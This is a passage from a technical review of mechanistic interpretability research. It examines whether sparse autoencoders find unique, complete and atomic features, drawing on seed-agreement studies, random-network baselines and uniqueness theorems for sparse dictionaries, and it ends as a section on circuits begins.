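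This sparser dictionary scores better on the training objective, and both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly. Apart from the two independent features, the activations contain either the first feature alone or the sum of the first two. Calling the intended dictionary correct therefore requires information beyond the activations, such as how the data arose or what the network does next.

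In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a simple linear classifier used to detect an initial S. This was about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the S direction.

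The model evidently uses a general direction for an initial S, and the autoencoder splits that direction between latents. This is evidence that the learned dictionary is incomplete, since it has no latent for the whole feature, and that the "short" latent isn't atomic. A canonical feature could still exist, since the linear classifier found a direction that the model uses. But the classifier needed labelled examples, so it could only find a feature that the researchers already had in mind.

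Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including the public ones for Gemma, and wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it, though one theory predicts that general features return at larger sizes. Chanin and colleagues worry less about splitting. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L, but a researcher can easily find both and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice because the gaps in when a latent activates seem arbitrary, and the examples that activate it most strongly don't reveal them.

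Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Dorrell also checked an autoencoder for GPT-2 against the rule that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is. On English text like its training data, none of 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule. Some pairs broke it when the autoencoder processed computer code or French and German Wikipedia. For example, one latent was rarely active on English text, mostly on French loan words, but was active so often on French text that it was active whenever a grammatical latent was. The lack of hierarchy in the dictionary therefore depends on the training text as well as on the objective.

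Latents with unexplained gaps also seem to become more common as dictionaries grow. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a latent, and measured how often the latent responded. The average response rate fell as dictionaries grew, across seven designs and sizes of up to a million latents. In one dictionary of that size, 82 of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores responded to at most half of the new passages. Poor passages do not explain most failures, since human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. The comparison between sizes is less certain, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 51% of latents at the smallest size in the Gemma collection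 and 79% at the largest.

Changing the training objective can reduce these problems. *C²R* (2026) adds a term that encourages consistency across samples. It reports less absorption and composition than competing methods, with similar reconstruction, on Gemma 2 2B and a model with 8 billion parameters. This suggests that the training method causes at least some of the failures. The paper measures composition by the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. In the colour-and-shape example, this is 0.5 for the nine composites, since "blue square" and "blue circle" share half of their squared length, and 0 for the six simple latents. But a low value does not show that latents are atomic, because random directions in a high-dimensional space would also have one.

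### Different random seeds

Changing the random seed is a more direct test of uniqueness than changing the dictionary size, because only the change in size alters the problem that the autoencoder has to solve.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, with different starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one between runs to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once using the decoder directions, which make up the dictionary. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

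By this rule, two runs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two runs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents, though not all, were hard to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict the latent's activity well. A single run can therefore miss features that people would recognise as meaningful.

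Gerasimov and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result from 96 runs on GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule with three runs on Pythia 70M, requiring a latent from one run to reappear in both of the others.

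| Study | Model | Latents | Share that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% (in both other runs) |

The figures of 30% and 75% are compatible. They measure nearly the same quantity, because an average reappearance rate is the share of one run's latents that a typical other run also contains. The matching rules differ in two ways. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several latents to match the same one, but they got almost the same matches when they required one-to-one matching. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, which can only lower the share, though they found that encoder and decoder similarity usually occur together.

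The choice of model and the dictionary size probably explain most of the gap. In Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found that runs overlapped less as the dictionary grew. Overlap was also much lower for Llama than for smaller models with the same number of latents per dimension. All these studies used the same data order in every run, which probably makes the runs more alike, so agreement may be even lower when the data also differ.

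### What the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. They then removed random sets of each kind, taking four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. At least in GPT-2, the decomposition is therefore closer to unique than the share of matching latents suggests, because the latents that nearly every run finds contribute most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

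The unstable latents also have some structure that recurs across runs. Their directions lie mostly within a subspace, and the subspace from one run describes the unstable latents of another almost as well as that run's own subspace does. Such a subspace could be canonical without having canonical axes, as with a round cloud. But by one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents occupy about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two that hold the days of the week. Some overlap between runs is also expected because every run has to reconstruct the same activations.

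To show how such instability can arise, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Nearly every run found the 80 other features, but a latent for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Grouping the inputs on which just one unstable latent was active partly recovered the 20 directions, so the activations contained information about the true features that the autoencoders had not used. The disagreement between runs therefore came partly from the training method, even though there were true features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

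Lim and colleagues tested whether the latents that reappear are really the same. Latents with many close neighbours tended to be stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternative directions. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is good evidence that the stable latents are real counterparts, rather than different features that fall within the 0.7 threshold because the region is crowded. The subspace explanation for the unstable latents remains open.

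The stable share also depends on how many latents an autoencoder may use at once. In the experiments on Pythia 70M, it was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The activations have only 512 dimensions, so a limit of 256 is a weak constraint, and many different descriptions can fit about equally well. The 3% figure exaggerates the effect, because only 21% of the latents in that dictionary were active often enough to study. About 16% of those were stable.

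In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The autoencoder's design makes a larger difference. With the older design, which penalises the sum of the activations, only 0.3% of latents were unstable and 81% were stable. But at about the same sparsity, this design explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the design that keeps the 64 largest activations.

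Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. If they are right, seed dependence is mainly evidence against the training method, because one of those optima might still be better than the rest. It is evidence against a unique decomposition only if the competing dictionaries are equally good. Even if every run agreed, the features might not be atomic. An autoencoder could find the same nine combinations of colour and shape every time, although each combination can be split into a colour and a shape.

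### Comparisons with random networks

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether people or language models can describe its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the descriptions would look worse if the network had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each latent from examples, then tried to recognise the tokens that activated it from that description.

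In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Both were far above those for a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model.

A random network still treats different words differently, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The autoencoders may therefore have found real structure in both cases, but in the random networks that structure came from the text. The result shows that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a latent matches something the model has learned, but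 it does not count against uniqueness, completeness or atomicity.

Agreement between runs is a better test in this respect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had good descriptions, but hardly any reappeared in other runs.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for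 every input, recovered 99.9%.

Since one design succeeded, the activations contained enough information to identify the features, and the other designs failed because of their training. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The reconstruction scores don't show how incomplete these dictionaries are. Because no design fully succeeded in this case, it is less clear how many of the missing features better training could recover.

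On real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. In the strictest versions, they fixed either the dictionary or the encoder directions at random values. In a softer version, training could adjust the dictionary, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the soft version came close to ordinary training on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary training, and its latents had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did equally well on a test of editing one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others.

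The soft version can still learn a great deal, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. It can then have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter versions did clearly worse on most measures. With a fixed random dictionary, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the editing test, where ordinary training scored 0.73. It matched ordinary training only at detecting a concept, such as a text's topic or language, from a single latent. With so many latents, a few will correlate with such a concept by chance.

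But suppose that two runs of the soft version start a latent in perpendicular directions, and both turn it as far as they can towards the same third direction, perpendicular to the first two. The resulting directions have a similarity of only 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Two dictionaries could therefore score almost as well as an ordinary one without sharing many entries. The standard measures are too weak to select a single dictionary, whether or not one of them is correct. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

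### Judging a dictionary as a whole

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to derive better measures from the purpose of a dictionary, which they take to be explaining a model in terms people understand. They want its "atomic interpretable units" to meet five criteria. Each latent should represent one concept, no two latents should represent the same concept, and the latents together should cover every concept. No latent should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active on any given input.

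They applied these criteria to more than 600 autoencoders, paying special attention to dominant latents, which account for the largest share of the total activation. To test whether a latent represents one concept, they gave a language model the latent's description and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly they activated the latent. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The difference is small and was not significant for two of the seven designs, but accuracy was lower for the latents where an error affects more of an explanation.

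Dominant latents were also more often redundant. They typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (latents whose dictionary directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs) as the average active latent. One possible cause is what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which an autoencoder splits one direction that the model uses into separate latents for different contexts. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but their dictionary directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had much the same effect on its predictions.

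The ranking result suggests that dominant latents are not atomic. Sharding is evidence against a unique decomposition, because the same direction could be divided by context in many other ways. Both findings are about learned dictionaries, so a better method might avoid these problems.

The criteria do not determine a unique dictionary either, because they depend on a list of concepts that someone has to supply. Zhang and Wang define a unit as atomic relative to such a list at a stated level of detail. For the coloured shapes, the six-latent dictionary meets the criteria if the concepts are colours and shapes, and the nine-latent dictionary meets them if the concepts are their combinations.

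## When a sparse decomposition is provably unique

Disagreement between training runs doesn't settle whether a best dictionary exists, but theorems about sparse sums address the question directly. If a network's activations are exactly sparse sums of fixed directions, and if enough combinations of features occur, then only one dictionary describes them most economically. Real activations meet these conditions at best approximately, so the theorems' relevance to real networks depends on how well their conclusion holds when the conditions are only roughly met.

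### A known dictionary

Suppose first that we know the dictionary D. A code is a list z of coefficients, one for each dictionary entry, and Dz is the activation it produces. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are nonzero. If every set of 2k entries is linearly independent, meaning that no entry in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then every activation has at most one k-sparse code.

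To prove uniqueness, suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero coefficients and any 2k columns of D are linearly independent, z = z′.

The condition is also necessary if coefficients may be negative. If some weighted sum of 2k entries is zero, moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

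Real reconstructions contain errors, so researchers use a stronger condition. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every sufficiently sparse v. Any small group of entries is then close to perpendicular. Uniqueness needs only the lower bound, the condition ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ that Peng and colleagues impose on dictionaries. If two k-sparse codes both come within ε of an activation, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/γ. Two entries with a cosine similarity of 0.98 limit γ to about 0.14, and the codes could then differ by 14 times the reconstruction error.

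A unique code may still be hard to find. Shi and colleagues note that a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width is nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Slower optimisation methods need a width only roughly proportional to that number. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is almost linear, so it can miss the code even when the dictionary makes that code unique.

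### An unknown dictionary

The activations alone can determine a unique dictionary. Suppose each input uses two features. Activations that combine tennis and England lie in one plane, and activations that combine tennis and Djokovic lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for tennis. If the activations fill these planes well enough, any other dictionary with two entries per input has to cover the same planes, so it contains the same lines.

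Peng and colleagues credit Hillar and Sommer, among others, with proofs that only one dictionary of a given size and description length fits sufficiently varied activations exactly. Their own theorem also compares dictionaries of different sizes and description lengths. Its one postulate is an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, that f(x) = Az(x) for every input x. The matrix A satisfies the lower bound above and has M columns of length one, which they call atomic directions. The vector z(x) has at most K nonzero coefficients, all positive.

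The theorem also assumes that the features are K-rich. If an input uses only a given set of K features, its coefficients are a point in K-dimensional space. Richness requires that, for every set of K features, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of these points. For K = 2, this means the ratio between the two coefficients must take infinitely many values for every pair of features.

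Now consider a competing dictionary with m entries and description length k, which also satisfies the lower bound. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if at least one of these conditions holds:

- m = M and k = K,
- k < K,
- m < M and k < 2K.

An efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly is provably the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries. No exact dictionary of any size has a shorter description length than the atomic one. An exact dictionary with even one fewer entry must use at least 2K entries for some input, twice as many as the atomic dictionary.

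The atomic dictionary is canonical only if we want the shortest descriptions, because other dictionaries of the same size can also be exact but need more entries for some scenes. Suppose "tree" and "sidewalk" are perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂, and we replace the entry for "tree" with one along a₁ − a₂. The dictionary is still exact, because adding "sidewalk" to the new entry gives back a lone tree. But a scene with a tree, no sidewalk and K − 1 other features now needs K + 1 entries instead of K.

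The atoms also depend on how the coefficients vary. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, if an object's colour and shape always have equal strength, every activation is a multiple of one of nine directions. A dictionary with nine entries such as "blue square" has K = 1 and satisfies all the theorem's premises, so these nine entries are the atoms. The dictionary of three colours and three shapes is smaller but needs two entries per object, which is the doubling that the theorem requires. Leask and colleagues would call the six entries atomic and the nine composite.

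If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, a single entry can no longer represent an object, and the six-entry dictionary becomes the most compact. The theorem still does not strictly apply, because richness requires every pair of features to occur together, and no object has two colours.

### The matching argument

The hardest case in the proof is a competing dictionary B with fewer than M entries and a description length k below 2K. Peng and colleagues show that each atomic direction can be paired with a different entry of B, so B must have at least M entries, which is a contradiction.

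1. Take any K atomic directions. Every input that uses them has a code in B with at most k entries, and B has only finitely many sets of k entries. By richness, the span of one such set contains all K directions. Each atomic direction therefore has a k-sparse code in B, and the codes of any K atomic directions together use fewer than 2K entries.
2. Any group of up to 2K atomic directions is linearly independent, so together their codes use at least as many entries as the group has members.
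3. By Hall's marriage theorem, every direction can have its own partner unless the codes of some group use fewer entries than the group has members. Suppose such a group exists, and take a smallest one. By step 2, it has more than 2K members.
4. Because the group is as small as possible, one can connect its members in a tree in which each link stands for a different entry that the codes at both ends use. Take a connected part of the tree with 2K links, and divide its 2K + 1 members into two sides so that every link runs from one side to the other. The smaller side has at most K members, but all 2K links end there, so the codes of those members use at least 2K entries. This contradicts step 1.

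For almost every choice of atomic directions, using a smaller dictionary far more than doubles the description length. Suppose the activations have d dimensions, the full dictionary has M entries, and the smaller one has m entries, with m greater than d. Peng and colleagues prove that the smaller dictionary's description length is at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M. In 3,072 dimensions, removing a tenth of the entries raises the description length to at least 309.

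### How much richness demands

Richness excludes features that cannot occur together, such as "written entirely in French" and "written entirely in Korean". It also excludes hierarchies, such as jazz and music, where the feature for jazz never occurs without the feature for music.

For K of 2 or more, no finite set of inputs is rich, since it gives only finitely many ratios between coefficients. The sparsest dictionary is then a trivial one that gives every input its own entry, so that K = 1. As long as no two activations are nearly parallel, this dictionary satisfies all the premises, so by the theorem, the atoms are the inputs themselves. Autoencoders approach the same useless extreme as researchers make them larger.

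Limiting the size of competing dictionaries rules out the trivial one, and the proof then works with finitely many inputs. But step 1 needs more inputs for each combination of features than there are sets of k dictionary entries. With 131,072 entries and k = 32, that is more than 10¹²⁸ inputs per combination. A better proof might need far fewer, but this one applies to an idealised network with unlimited inputs.

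### Which features a small dictionary recovers

In practice, dictionaries are probably too small to hold every feature and reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the m most common. For any desired accuracy, there is a constant C that does not depend on m or M, such that a good dictionary of size m recovers every feature with

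pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

A dictionary is good if, with at most K entries per input, its squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size. It recovers a feature if one of its entries points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. A milder assumption about the data replaces richness. Every input has exactly K active features, for any two features each is sometimes active without the other, and the K coefficients vary over the whole range from 0 to 1 without concentrating anywhere.

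Common features come first because missing one would add too much error. A dictionary that keeps the m most common features and drops the rest has squared error at most K·T(m), so a good dictionary's error is at most a constant times T(m). Missing feature i would add an error proportional to pᵢ, so a good dictionary cannot miss it when pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m).

The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the theorem guarantees on the order of m^(1 − 1/α) features. For α = 2, this is the square root of m, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks as the dictionary grows.

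The constant is a bigger problem. For K = 32, the proof's value of C exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ even with the most favourable values of the other parameters, so the theorem provides no guarantee at realistic sizes. The true constant may be far smaller. In simulations with 4,096 features, eight of them active at a time, autoencoders recovered many more features than the formula suggests. The recovery principle is best treated as a source of predictions, with experiments providing the evidence for it.

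### Parents and children

Hierarchies violate the assumption that each feature is sometimes active without any given other feature. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families with one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the parent's probability is at least C·T(⌊m/3⌋), where T now sums the probabilities of the remaining families, a good dictionary recovers on which inputs each of the three features is active.

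This version does not guarantee the right directions, because of a simple identity. Let a_p and a_c be the directions of a parent and a child, with coefficients z_p and z_c. Then, for any λ ≥ 0,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p).

The right-hand side uses a different direction for the child and a different coefficient for the parent. The child's coefficient is unchanged, and the parent's is still positive on the same inputs, because the child is active only when the parent is. If the two directions are perpendicular and λ = 1, the child's new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the old one. Both decompositions have the same size, sparsity and error. In a hierarchy, the activation patterns can therefore be canonical even though the directions are not.

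The identity also explains absorption. If parent and child always have equal strength, λ = −1 is possible too. The parent's coefficient then becomes zero whenever the child is active, and the child's direction becomes the sum of the two. The theorem's assumption that strengths vary freely rules this out. Under that assumption, the parent spans one plane with its first child and another with its second, and sharing the parent's direction covers both planes with three entries instead of four.

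This is compatible with Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is, because the two theorems concern different objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes the sum of the coefficients, so merging two such features reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues' objective allows up to K nonzero entries per input without penalty, so merging helps only if K is too small.

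### Compatibility with the clustering theorem

Kleinberg co-authored the uniqueness theorem, which does not conflict with the earlier impossibility theorem for clustering. A clustering method must handle every possible distance function, whereas the uniqueness theorem applies to one network at a time, and only if that network's activations are exact sparse sums.

Requiring exact reconstruction also removes the choice between levels of detail that causes the conflict in clustering. Kleinberg assumes that distinct points are a positive distance apart, so a dictionary that represents each point by one entry with a fixed coefficient is exact only if every point is its own cluster. Any coarser partition is simpler but less accurate, and the distances do not determine how much accuracy to give up. If each point can be a sum of several entries, the dictionary can be exact and still much smaller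 than the dataset, so we can require zero error and then look for the shortest description. If reconstruction is only approximate, the trade-off returns and someone has to choose m and k.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors for about 90 million texts, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the total grew.

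If small dictionaries recover the most common features, larger ones should contain them too. Peng and colleagues counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. They also trained some of the Gemini dictionaries again with a different random seed.

| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched with another seed, Gemini |
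|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% for 4,096 latents is strong evidence against the view that larger dictionaries simply replace broad features with narrower ones, but it is also the most favourable row. At 32,768 latents, a larger dictionary preserves Gemini latents almost as often as a second run of the same size does, so training randomness may explain most of the losses. At 512 latents, training is reproducible, but many latents still disappear in larger dictionaries.

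Peng and colleagues suggest that such latents are "molecules", mixtures of several atomic directions. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the largest dictionary has separate latents for these. This is plausible, but it assumes that the latents of the largest dictionary are the atoms, which is the point in question.

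Common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But an autoencoder is trained on more examples of common patterns, so we would expect it to learn them more reliably even if they were not atomic.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share the features that are common in both. With 16,384 latents and five training sets, between 26% and 59% of autoencoder directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components. Eight of the ten pairs of training sets had texts in common, which should help both methods. Autoencoders therefore depend less on the choice of texts than principal components do, but many latents had no match, some of them probably because of the random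 seed.

The third prediction is that parent features that disappear in medium-sized dictionaries return in large ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. On average, the best single latent for both parent and child categories was most accurate in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

In Gemini, detection of words starting with "a" dips as predicted. In the smallest dictionary, the best latent for "a" detected at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the best latent detected all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of each other group. In the one with 131,072, the best latent detected at least 93% of every group.

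The 2,048-latent dictionary could use only 32 latents at a time, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers also allowed 128 in smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This fits the theory, which requires the right K, but enlarging the dictionary alone may therefore not restore a parent latent. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found more absorption in wider dictionaries of a language model.

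### Unstable codes and approximate reconstruction

Nelson and colleagues proved in their impossibility theorem that even a stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. The dictionary in their proof has at least k + 2 entries in only k dimensions, so it violates the restricted isometry property. Peng and colleagues' premises therefore rule out this dictionary, but ordinary autoencoder training does not.

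No one can check the full property for a large dictionary. With 4,096 entries and 40 active at a time, it covers about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 entries. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for groups that occur in the data. If S is the set of entries active on at least one of two randomly drawn inputs, their approximate condition is that the two inequalities hold for every code whose nonzero coefficients lie in S.

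They prove that if two autoencoders satisfy this condition and have small enough reconstruction errors, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, up to the order and signs of the entries. The differences go to zero as the largest error ε does. The proof again intersects subspaces, but allows them to be slightly misaligned.

Nelson and colleagues make milder assumptions about the data than Peng and colleagues' richness assumption. For each entry, some pair of inputs must share only that entry. Any two entries must also occur in some pair of inputs that share no entries. Coloured shapes meet both requirements, although no object has two colours. For each set of active entries that occurs, the coefficients must vary in all k dimensions. Nelson and colleagues originally assumed less about this variation, but found a gap in the proof when they checked it in Lean.

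The theorem covers approximate reconstruction only when the error is extremely small. With 40 active entries, the error must be below 10⁻³³ times the length of the longest activation. On activations of length one from the language model Pythia 160M, the autoencoders had mean squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore does not apply to them. Reducing the error might still help make the decomposition unique, but this has to be tested experimentally.

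Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a standard autoencoder. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty for violating the approximate condition, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, two standard autoencoders had an average dictionary similarity of 0.61 after matching. With all three changes, the similarity was 0.999, and the two autoencoders activated almost exactly the same entries. This comparison favours the new design, because the artificial codes contain negative coefficients, which a standard autoencoder cannot produce.

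The results for Pythia 160M were much less clear. Overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Autoencoder | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

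An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs agree on about 23 of 40 active entries. Allowing negative coefficients raises this to about 31. The isometry penalty improved the condition it targets but reduced the overlap, except in a vision model, where the overlap increased. The most accurate autoencoder was the least consistent. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of optimisation. They may be right, but the disagreement could also arise if real activations have several sparse descriptions of similar quality.

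### Spurious minima

A unique best dictionary is of little use if training stops at a different one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input contains only one of them, and the autoencoder has two latents but can activate only one at a time. Suppose the first latent responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second never activates. Each feature then contributes a squared error of ½, for a total of 1.

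A perfect solution exists, with one latent for each feature, but gradient descent can't reach it from here. Neither the encoder nor the output (½, ½) can be improved while the other is fixed, and the second latent stays off under small changes because the first always has the larger response. Tang and colleagues prove that for every achievable way of dividing the features among the latents so that some latent responds to at least two, there is a point with positive error where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help. Changing both together might still reduce the error at some of these points, so they don't all necessarily stop training.

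They also show that an autoencoder can reach zero error without finding any of the true features. In the same example, one latent could respond to the first feature with strength 0.8 and to the second with strength 0.6, while another latent does the reverse. A suitable decoder would still reconstruct both features perfectly. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem because every input now needs two latents instead of one. The limit on description length therefore has to be strict enough to exclude such mixtures.

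Tang and colleagues' theory uses an approximation that counts only inputs with a single active feature, and they prove it accurate only when features are extremely rare. Features are less rare in their benchmark, which has 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and up to about ten active per input. A design that keeps a fixed number of latents active recovered 85% of the features with a similarity above 0.95, while the older design, which penalises the sum of the coefficients, recovered none. When some latents were fixed at known feature directions, the first design recovered 88% of the remaining features, but this requires knowing some features in advance.

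The recovery principle assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. These traps can prevent that, so training may fail to recover the features because of the optimiser, even when the activations have a unique sparse description.

### Linearity, sparsity and the choice of model

The postulate of exact linearity has no error term, and features such as the circle of weekdays challenge it. Peng and colleagues reply that curved structures can arise from ordinary features whose activations are correlated. They selected twelve month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary and found that the activations, without the directions, reproduce the geometry of the calendar. The theory can therefore accommodate such structures, but this result does not establish that the twelve latents are the right units, since many different sets of latents can cover the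 same curve.

The theorems also treat K as a property of the network, but researchers have to guess it. If reconstruction were exact, K would be the shortest description length that achieves zero error. In practice, the error falls as autoencoders use more latents, and no value of K is identifiable as the right one. The choice affects the results. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents instead of 32 in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, the share of persistent directions fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

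Embedding models may also be unusually favourable subjects. They summarise a complete text in one vector, whereas a generative model keeps a vector for every token at every layer and uses it to compute later ones. A generative model's vectors may therefore contain intermediate results that don't correspond to any property of the text, and these need not be sparse. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Evidence from generative models is mixed, since training runs agreed much less on Llama 3 8B than on GPT-2.

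## Whether a computation has one circuit or one algorithm

A list of features describes what a network represents, but not how it computes one feature from others. Even if every layer had canonical features, several procedures might connect them equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a given behaviour, and found that the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation almost never singled out one candidate.

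### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an algorithm and a mapping from its variables to parts of the network. Researchers can start with either one.

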